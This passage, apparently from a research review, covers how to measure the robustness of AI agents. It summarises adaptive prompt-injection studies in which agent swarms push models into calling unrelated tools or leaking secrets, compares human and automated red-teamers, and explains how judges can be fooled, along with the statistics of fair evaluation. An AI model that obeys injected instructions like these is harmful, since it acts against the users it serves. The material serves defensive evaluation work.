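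*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) provides stronger evidence. The attacker was a group of 16 cooperating agents that worked in eight teams, shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. In each of 100 invented tasks, they tried to make the target model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. Any safeguards outside the Gemini models were switched off. The table shows the share of tasks on which every attempt failed.

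| Target model | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon would seem immune if it were tested only against the weaker attackers. Its resistance fell to 87% when it was also the attacker, and doubling the number of attempts lowered that to 66%.

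However, a weak attack can hide part of the improvement from one model to the next. Gemini 4 Argon led Gemini 3.8 Flash by 24 points against the weakest attacker and by 56 points against the strongest. A stronger attack lowers each model's score but doesn't always shrink the difference between two models.

Attackers can also learn from one task to the next. In one test, the attacking agents started with an empty list of strategies and added to it after each success. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the attacks on 5% of tasks, compared with 35% when the list stayed empty. Testing each task separately can therefore underestimate an attacker who works through many of them.

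Most of the goals in these tasks were harmless, such as recording a blood pressure reading. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to separate a model's ability to ignore injected instructions from its reluctance to do obvious damage. The same models might more often resist an instruction to steal money.

### Defenses outside the model

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds to try to extract secrets from a model. The study covered nine set-ups and over 20,000 attacks. The attacker eventually got past every defense that depended on the model's own behavior. The only defense that held up was ordinary software that checked each answer before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Secrets are a favorable case for this defense because software can compare an answer with a known list,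 and no such list exists for most of the actions an agent can take.

Other designs fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues did not test these designs because the attack was bound to fail on most of their selected tasks. Such designs suit only some tasks, because an agent often has to read an email or a web page to know what to do next. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing these and similar defenses against attackers who know the defenses' rules. In June 2026, the researchers considered it an open question whether the defenses' near-zero attack success rates would hold up in such tests.

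### People and automated attackers

Simple programs find better attacks on image classifiers than people do, but at least until recently, people found better attacks on language models. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and an automated search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defense. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%.

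This comparison favors the people because it compares the combined efforts of many participants with a single run of the search. Only three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

In Kahn (2026), *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that developers have made their models substantially more robust since the company's first public contest in 2024, and that fewer people now have the skills to attack them. He recalls that attackers in that contest broke some models within minutes. The best-protected models took many hours, but attackers still usually broke them within about a day.

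Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from Gray Swan's contest succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They take this as a sign that human testing may be close to its limit. But reusing attacks from the contest is closer to a static test, so the result doesn't show that skilled people would fail if they could study the new models and adapt.

### Errors by automated judges

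Developers often use another language model to judge whether an attack worked. Nasr and colleagues warn that these judges can be fooled like any other model. When they tested StruQ, their automated attack raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, without achieving anything meaningful. For this reason, they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

The longer an attacker searches, the more likely it is that an error by the judge affects the result. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 3% of harmless answers as successful attacks, and an attacker makes 100 attempts that all produce harmless answers. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is $1-0.97^{100}$, or about 95%. A judge that looks accurate on single answers could therefore make almost any defense seem broken.

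Errors in the other direction make a defense look better than it is. Kurakin and colleagues score attacks with fixed rules rather than a language model, and these rules require the right tool and almost exactly the right details. In one example, the injected instruction is to record a patient's blood pressure and heart rate. A model that records the blood pressure correctly but enters a heart rate of 70 instead of 64 scores 0.82. This is below the threshold of 0.99, so the attack counts as a failure even though the model obeyed the attacker. The automatic checks in the contest by Nasr and colleagues also sometimes went wrong, so human judges handled appeals.

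### Does every system need to withstand an unlimited attacker?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defense can be broken, not how much work it takes. Many real attackers have less computing power, and someone who plants an instruction on a web page may never see how a particular agent reacts to it. *RAISED* defends static tests on these grounds, treating them as an answer to a separate question, and does not settle the question of robustness to adaptive attackers. Nasr and colleagues also accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks, although they consider detectors only one part of a defense.

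A defense that a determined attacker can break may still force the attacker to make more attempts. The median number of attempts before a success was 14 for the undefended Llama-3.3-70B, 37 for Meta-SecAlign and 93 for Meta-SecAlign with PIGuard. If a provider has a 2% chance of noticing and blocking the attacker at each attempt, an attacker who needs 14 attempts escapes notice about 75% of the time. This falls to 47% with 37 attempts and 15% with 93.

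In a 2022 project, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, measured how long human attackers needed to find a classifier's failures. Redwood trained the classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets injured. Contractors searched for injuries that the classifier missed, and Redwood trained it further on what they found. This roughly doubled the time a contractor needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

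Redwood's researchers wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never let through text describing an injury. They later said their first account had been too positive for such weak results. Some obvious injuries still got past the classifier, and adversarial training had not lowered the failure rate on randomly sampled text. Poor choices in their own training process might explain the result, so they didn't conclude that adversarial training can't work.

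Extra work protects a system only if the attacker has to repeat it for each attack. An attacker who can practice on a private copy of the system can make the 37 attempts once and then reuse the finished attack on every victim it will fool.

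## How can a gain in resilience be measured fairly?

A fair test compares a system trained with perturbations to one that had the same amount of training without them. It reports both systems' success rates with and without perturbation, and it covers enough tasks and training runs to make luck an unlikely explanation for any gain. Claiming resilience in the strict sense also requires tracking performance over time. Seemingly minor choices at any of these steps can create a gain, erase it or change which system performs better.

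### The choice of metric can decide the winner

Researchers commonly report the robustness gap, perturbed accuracy, or retention, which is perturbed accuracy divided by clean accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores robustness as retention, capped at 1.

The table applies all three to the runtime-error tests in AgentRobustBench, where an agent's first tool call fails. The accuracies come from results that Zhou and colleagues published for each model.

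| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with runtime errors | Gap | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 51.8% | 34.3% | 17.4 points | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 57.3% | 36.8% | 20.5 points | 64% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.9% | 49.9% | 25.0 points | 67% |
| LoopTool-32B | 77.9% | 38.3% | 39.6 points | 49% |

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's gap is less than half of LoopTool-32B's, and its retention is much better. But LoopTool-32B completed more tasks both with and without errors, so these results give a company no reason to choose the smaller model. With errors, LoopTool-32B led by only 457 successes to 410 in 1,194 tests. Those tests reuse the same 199 tasks, so a different set of tasks might reverse the lead.

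The gap and retention can also disagree with each other. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct has a smaller gap than Qwen3-14B but slightly lower retention.

Both measures can improve even when the system solves no additional tasks. If training lowers clean accuracy from 80% to 60% and leaves perturbed accuracy at 40%, the gap halves and retention rises from 50% to 67%, although the system is worse on clean inputs and no better on perturbed ones. Developers should therefore always report both accuracies alongside any measure calculated from them.

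Which model is better in practice depends on how often things go wrong. If a share $q$ of tasks runs into an error, the overall success rate is:

$$(1-q)\times\text{clean accuracy}+q\times\text{perturbed accuracy}$$

LoopTool-32B is three points ahead of Qwen3-14B on clean tasks and almost 12 points behind on tasks with errors. At face value, LoopTool-32B is the better choice only if fewer than about 20% of tasks include an error.

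### A gain depends on the baseline

Zhou and colleagues mainly compared their perturbed training with the same training on clean examples. The original model, before either kind of tool training, provides a second baseline.

| Version of Qwen2.5-3B | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with runtime errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8% | 37.1% | 23.7 points |
| Clean tool training | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 points |
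| Perturbed tool training | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 points |

Training under perturbation cuts the gap by 27% relative to clean training, but by less than 3% relative to the original model. It raises accuracy with runtime errors by 8.9 points over clean training and by 4.1 points over the original model. Clean training lowered this accuracy by 4.8 points, so more than half of the 8.9-point gain comes from avoiding that drop.

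Comparing the perturbation-trained model with the clean-trained version isolates the effect of the perturbations, because the rest of the training recipe was the same. Comparing it with the original model measures what a user gains from the whole process. Zhou and colleagues tested statistical significance only for the first comparison. For the second, a rough 95% interval for the 4.1-point gain runs from about 0 to 8 points, even when the 1,194 tests, which are not independent, are treated as if they were.

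A third baseline is the alternative that takes the fewest resources. For runtime errors, that might be the original model with clearer error messages, which helped other models considerably in experiments by Woo and colleagues.

### Is a difference of eight tasks more than luck?

In the prompt-injection experiments by He and colleagues, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against an agent trained on *PISmith*'s attacks and on 11 of 40 against one trained on RL-Hammer's. If the two results came from separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be:

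$$\sqrt{\frac{0.475\times0.525}{40}+\frac{0.275\times0.725}{40}}\approx 0.106$$

The difference is 20 points, with a 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) of about −1 to +41 points. The data are therefore compatible with no difference and with a very large one. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take about 690 tasks per agent.

Both agents faced the same 40 tasks, so a paired test is more suitable. It ignores the tasks on which both agents gave the same result and looks only at those where one resisted and the other didn't. If the agents are equally robust, each such task is like a coin toss. The totals of 19 and 11 fit many different splits:

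| Attack succeeded only against the *PISmith*-trained agent | Attack succeeded only against the RL-Hammer-trained agent | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tasks | 0 tasks | 0.8% |
| 12 tasks | 4 tasks | 8% |
| 19 tasks | 11 tasks | 20% |

The first split would be strong evidence of a difference, and the last would be weak evidence. Readers can't tell from the totals which split occurred, so researchers should publish the result for each task. Each total here is also the highest of three attack success rates, which makes it more likely to be high by chance.

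Zhou and colleagues found that training on other kinds of perturbation raised accuracy on misleading tool information from 18.8% to 23.0% across 696 tests. Treating the two results as separate samples gives an interval of about −0.1 to 8.5 points for this gain, which includes zero. The researchers' paired analysis narrows the interval to 1.6 to 6.8 points, which excludes zero. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing, together with averaging over repeated answers, can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can.

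Even the paired interval is probably too narrow, because many of the 696 tests are variations on the same task. An agent that misunderstands a task is likely to fail several variations of it, so those variations provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem by resampling whole questions, with all their rewordings, instead of individual rewordings. It also cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

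Comparing many systems or perturbations makes false discoveries more likely. With 22 perturbations and the usual 5% threshold, a training method with no effect would produce about one "significant" result on average. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalyzed a ranking of nine language models and corrected for comparing all 36 pairs. After this correction, three of the eight differences between adjacent models in the ranking were no longer significant.

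### How the choice of tasks can create a gain

He and colleagues picked their 40 tasks from a set of 420, using only tasks where static attacks had already succeeded against an undefended model. Running both of their attack searches on all 420 tasks could have taken up to 209,160 attempts per agent.

This kind of selection would make a before-and-after comparison misleading. Suppose attacks succeed against an untrained agent on 40 of 420 tasks, and against a trained agent on 40 different tasks. The two agents are equally vulnerable, but on the first 40 tasks alone, the attack success rate drops from 100% to 0%.

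The comparison of 19 with 11 avoids this problem because neither trained agent was used to select the tasks. It still covers only one type of task, and the ranking might differ on others. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings of agents vary with the sample of tasks and its mix of difficulty. A developer who can afford only 40 tests could draw them at random from the full set, or use a model outside the comparison to choose them.

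### Measuring recovery over time

All the measures so far produce one number per test, so they can't separate a brief failure from a lasting one. Tjhay and colleagues followed an agent's reward over time in their simulated power grid and compared it with the same agent's reward in an undisturbed run. Let $b_t$ be the undisturbed reward at time $t$ and $p_t$ the disturbed one. If the disturbance starts at $t_0$ and the test ends at $T$, the area lost is:

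$$A=\sum_{t=t_0}^{T}(b_t-p_t)$$

They also find the lowest point after the disturbance, $t_{\min}$, and the highest point after that, $t_{\max}$. The time to degrade is $t_{\min}-t_0$ and the time to recover is $t_{\max}-t_{\min}$. In one example, reward fell for about 190 steps and then took about 110 to recover. Another measure compares the grid's state in the two runs, which shows whether the agent undid the effects of its bad decisions.

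Marking recovery at the highest later point gives a recovery time even to an agent that only gets halfway back, and it can make recovery look slow when scores vary randomly near the end of a test. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), which studies people rather than AI systems, instead marks recovery at the first lasting return to a preset share of the starting level, such as 90%.

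For example, an agent normally completes 90% of its tasks. After a supplier changes its database, the agent's daily success rates are 50%, 60%, 82%, 70%, 83%, 85% and 88%. Ninety percent of the starting level is 81%. The recovery time, counted from the low on day 1, depends on the rule:

- The agent first gets above 81% on day 3, which gives two days.
- It starts a run of three days above 81% on day 5, which gives four days.
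- It reaches its highest level on day 7, which gives six days.

The area lost is 112 percentage-point days under all three rules. Researchers should choose the rule before they see the data, because otherwise they could pick the one that gives the most flattering number.

Area also has a weakness, because later gains can offset earlier losses. *RESMETRIC* (2025), a tool for analyzing such curves, points out that the average loss becomes negative if a system ends up better than it started. For example, 20 days at five points above normal exactly cancel out two days at 50 points below it, although the outage may have done serious harm.

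Tjhay and colleagues found a survival rate below 30% when an attacker had learned when and how to alter the agent's readings, yet the reward appeared to drop no more than it did under random noise. A reward curve can therefore fail to show whether the grid keeps running, which is the most important outcome, so researchers need to report survival as well.

The test also has to distinguish an agent that adapts from one that merely waits. If a broken tool starts working again after an hour, almost any agent will appear to recover. Leaving the tool broken shows whether the agent finds another way to do its job.

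Recovery can also take a lot of extra work, which success rates don't show. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) tested ten methods for controlling a simulated household robot on 400 tasks. Its recovery cost metric adds up the extra planning, movement and risk from when the robot leaves its normal course until it returns, relative to the work left in the task. Two of the methods, Reflexion and CoPAL, had success rates of 56.3% and 55.8%, but their recovery costs differed by a factor of 4.8.

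The same study defines stress capacity as the highest level of stress at which the robot meets preset limits on progress, recovery cost, stability and safety. Taken literally, this definition means that a robot that fails at level 0.4 but happens to pass at 0.6 has a capacity of 0.6. It would be safer to report the lowest level at which the robot fails.

### Consistency and fault tolerance

An agent that handles a failure once may not handle it the next time. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) measures this with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task. If one agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, its pass^2 is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If another always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass^2 is 80%. Their average success rates are identical, but users of the second agent can learn which tasks to give it.

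Rabanser and colleagues instead measure consistency by scoring each task $(2\hat p-1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of successful attempts, and averaging over tasks. The first agent scores 0.36 and the second scores 1. An agent that fails every time would also score 1, so the score means little without the success rate. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in overall reliability.

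*ReliabilityBench* combines consistency with two kinds of perturbation. The level $\varepsilon$ sets how heavily the test rewords a request, and $\lambda$ sets how often tools fail. The result is a "reliability surface":

$$R(k,\varepsilon,\lambda)=\text{average pass}^k\text{ at rewording level }\varepsilon\text{ and fault level }\lambda$$

A surface shows the effects of combined perturbations, which separate tests would miss. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, succeeded 96.9% of the time with the original wording and 88.1% with moderate rewording. With both moderate rewording and moderate tool failures, its consistency over two attempts was 84.0%.

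Gupta also counted how often agents recovered from a fault. ReAct, a simple agent design that alternates between reasoning and acting, recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%). Reflexion, which adds a step for reviewing failures, recovered from 35 of 52 (67.3%). Gupta concludes that simpler designs hold up better under stress, but the 95% interval for this difference runs from about −3 to +31 points. Gupta also found that rate limits do more damage than timeouts, based on 75 successes in 80 runs with rate limits and 79 in 80 with timeouts. The benchmark used only 20 tasks and two attempts per task, so its definitions are more useful than its rankings.

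Tests at a single strength can also hide an effect. When Zhou and colleagues gave an agent misleading tool information, its accuracy was 6.9%, and adding a typo to the request didn't change that. Accuracy had little room left to fall, so this result doesn't show that typos are harmless.

### Attack success depends on the number of attempts

For attacks, the number of attempts works like a perturbation strength. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is:

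$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed about 63% of the time. The formula assumes that every task is equally vulnerable, which is rarely true. The table compares two imaginary defenses. With defense X, each attempt has a 1% chance of success on every task. With defense Y, each attempt has a 10% chance of success on a fifth of the tasks and no chance on the others.

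| Attempts per task | Attack success rate, defense X | Attack success rate, defense Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 10% | 13% |
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 20% |

One model can look twice as resilient as another after one attack attempt and far less resilient after 100. A single attack success rate can't show this, so researchers should plot the rate against the number of attempts. This requires no extra testing if the search stops at its first success and the researchers record which attempt succeeded. For adaptive attacks, they have to measure the curve instead of calculating it, because an attacker who learns from failures is more likely to succeed on later attempts.

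A measured attack success rate of zero also has a margin of error. One attack search by He and colleagues succeeded on none of 40 tasks against their defended Llama-8B. If the true success rate for similar tasks were 7%, a test of 40 tasks would still find no successes about 5% of the time.

### A worked experimental design

Imagine a developer who wants to train a customer-service agent to cope with failing tools. A fair experiment could go like this:

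1. **Write down the claim first.** The developer expects training with timeouts and server errors to raise the success rate when 20% of tool calls fail in these ways. This is the main measure. The developer also decides in advance that a loss of more than two points on clean tasks would be unacceptable.
2. **Copy real failures.** Service logs supply the types of error, their wording, how often they occur and how long they last. Some simulated calls should go through and then report an error, so that careless retries do damage.
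3. **Train a control.** A second agent starts from the same model and gets the same tasks, computing power and effort at tuning, but no failures. Equal computing power is a better match than equal training steps, because retries make attempts longer. The developer also tests the original model, with and without clearer error messages.
4. **Repeat the training.** Five runs of each method, with different random seeds, show how much the result depends on luck in training.
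5. **Hold out whole families.** The developer uses rate limits for tuning and keeps plausible but wrong data for the final test. Neither appears in training.
6. **Include a natural shift.** The agents also work with recorded tool responses from a real outage that the developer did not design or alter.
7. **Vary the strength.** Failure rates range from 0% to 40% per call. In some tests a tool stays broken, and the developer records how far performance falls and how long it takes to return to 90% of its earlier level.
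8. **Attack the finished agents.** An attacker who knows the training method, and revises each prompt injection after seeing the response, gets up to 300 attempts per task. Training on tool failures might change how an agent treats instructions in tool results, even if the developer makes no claim about security.
9. **Check the test itself.** *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and includes cases with a known effect, which should show one. Here the developer could compare control runs with one another and add a deliberately weakened agent.
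10. **Analyze by task.** All agents attempt the same 500 tasks, and the analysis pairs their results and resamples both whole tasks and training runs.

Suppose the five control runs score 47%, 50%, 52%, 46% and 49% on the main measure, and the five runs with failures score 54%, 59%, 51%, 57% and 55%. The averages are 48.8% and 55.2%, a gain of 6.4 points. With only one run of each method, the difference could have come out anywhere from −1 to +13 points. Counting only the variation between runs, the 95% interval is about 2.4 to 10.4 points. Allowing for the choice of tasks might widen it to 1.6 to 11.2. The other invented results are:

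| Test | Control | Trained with failures | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 66.0% | 65.6% | −0.4 points (−3.1 to +2.3) |
| Timeouts and server errors on 20% of calls | 48.8% | 55.2% | +6.4 points (+1.6 to +11.2) |
| Plausible but wrong data (held out) | 41.0% | 41.6% | +0.6 points (−3.9 to +5.1) |
| Recorded outage | 45.1% | 48.3% | +3.2 points (−1.4 to +7.8) |
| Prompt injection success within 300 attempts | 38% | 41% | +3 points (−5 to +11) |

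The developer can't say that the training left clean accuracy intact, because the interval includes losses larger than the two-point limit. The recorded outage only weakly suggests a benefit in real use. An accurate claim would be: "Compared with equal training without failures, training with simulated timeouts and server errors raised task completion by about 6 points (95% interval 1.6 to 11.2) when 20% of tool calls failed in those ways. We found no clear gain on wrong data or in a recorded outage, and no sign of better resistance to prompt injection. We can't rule out a loss of about 3 points on ordinary tasks." The developer could call this agent more robust to those two errors, but would also need to show improved recovery times in step 7 to call it more resilient.
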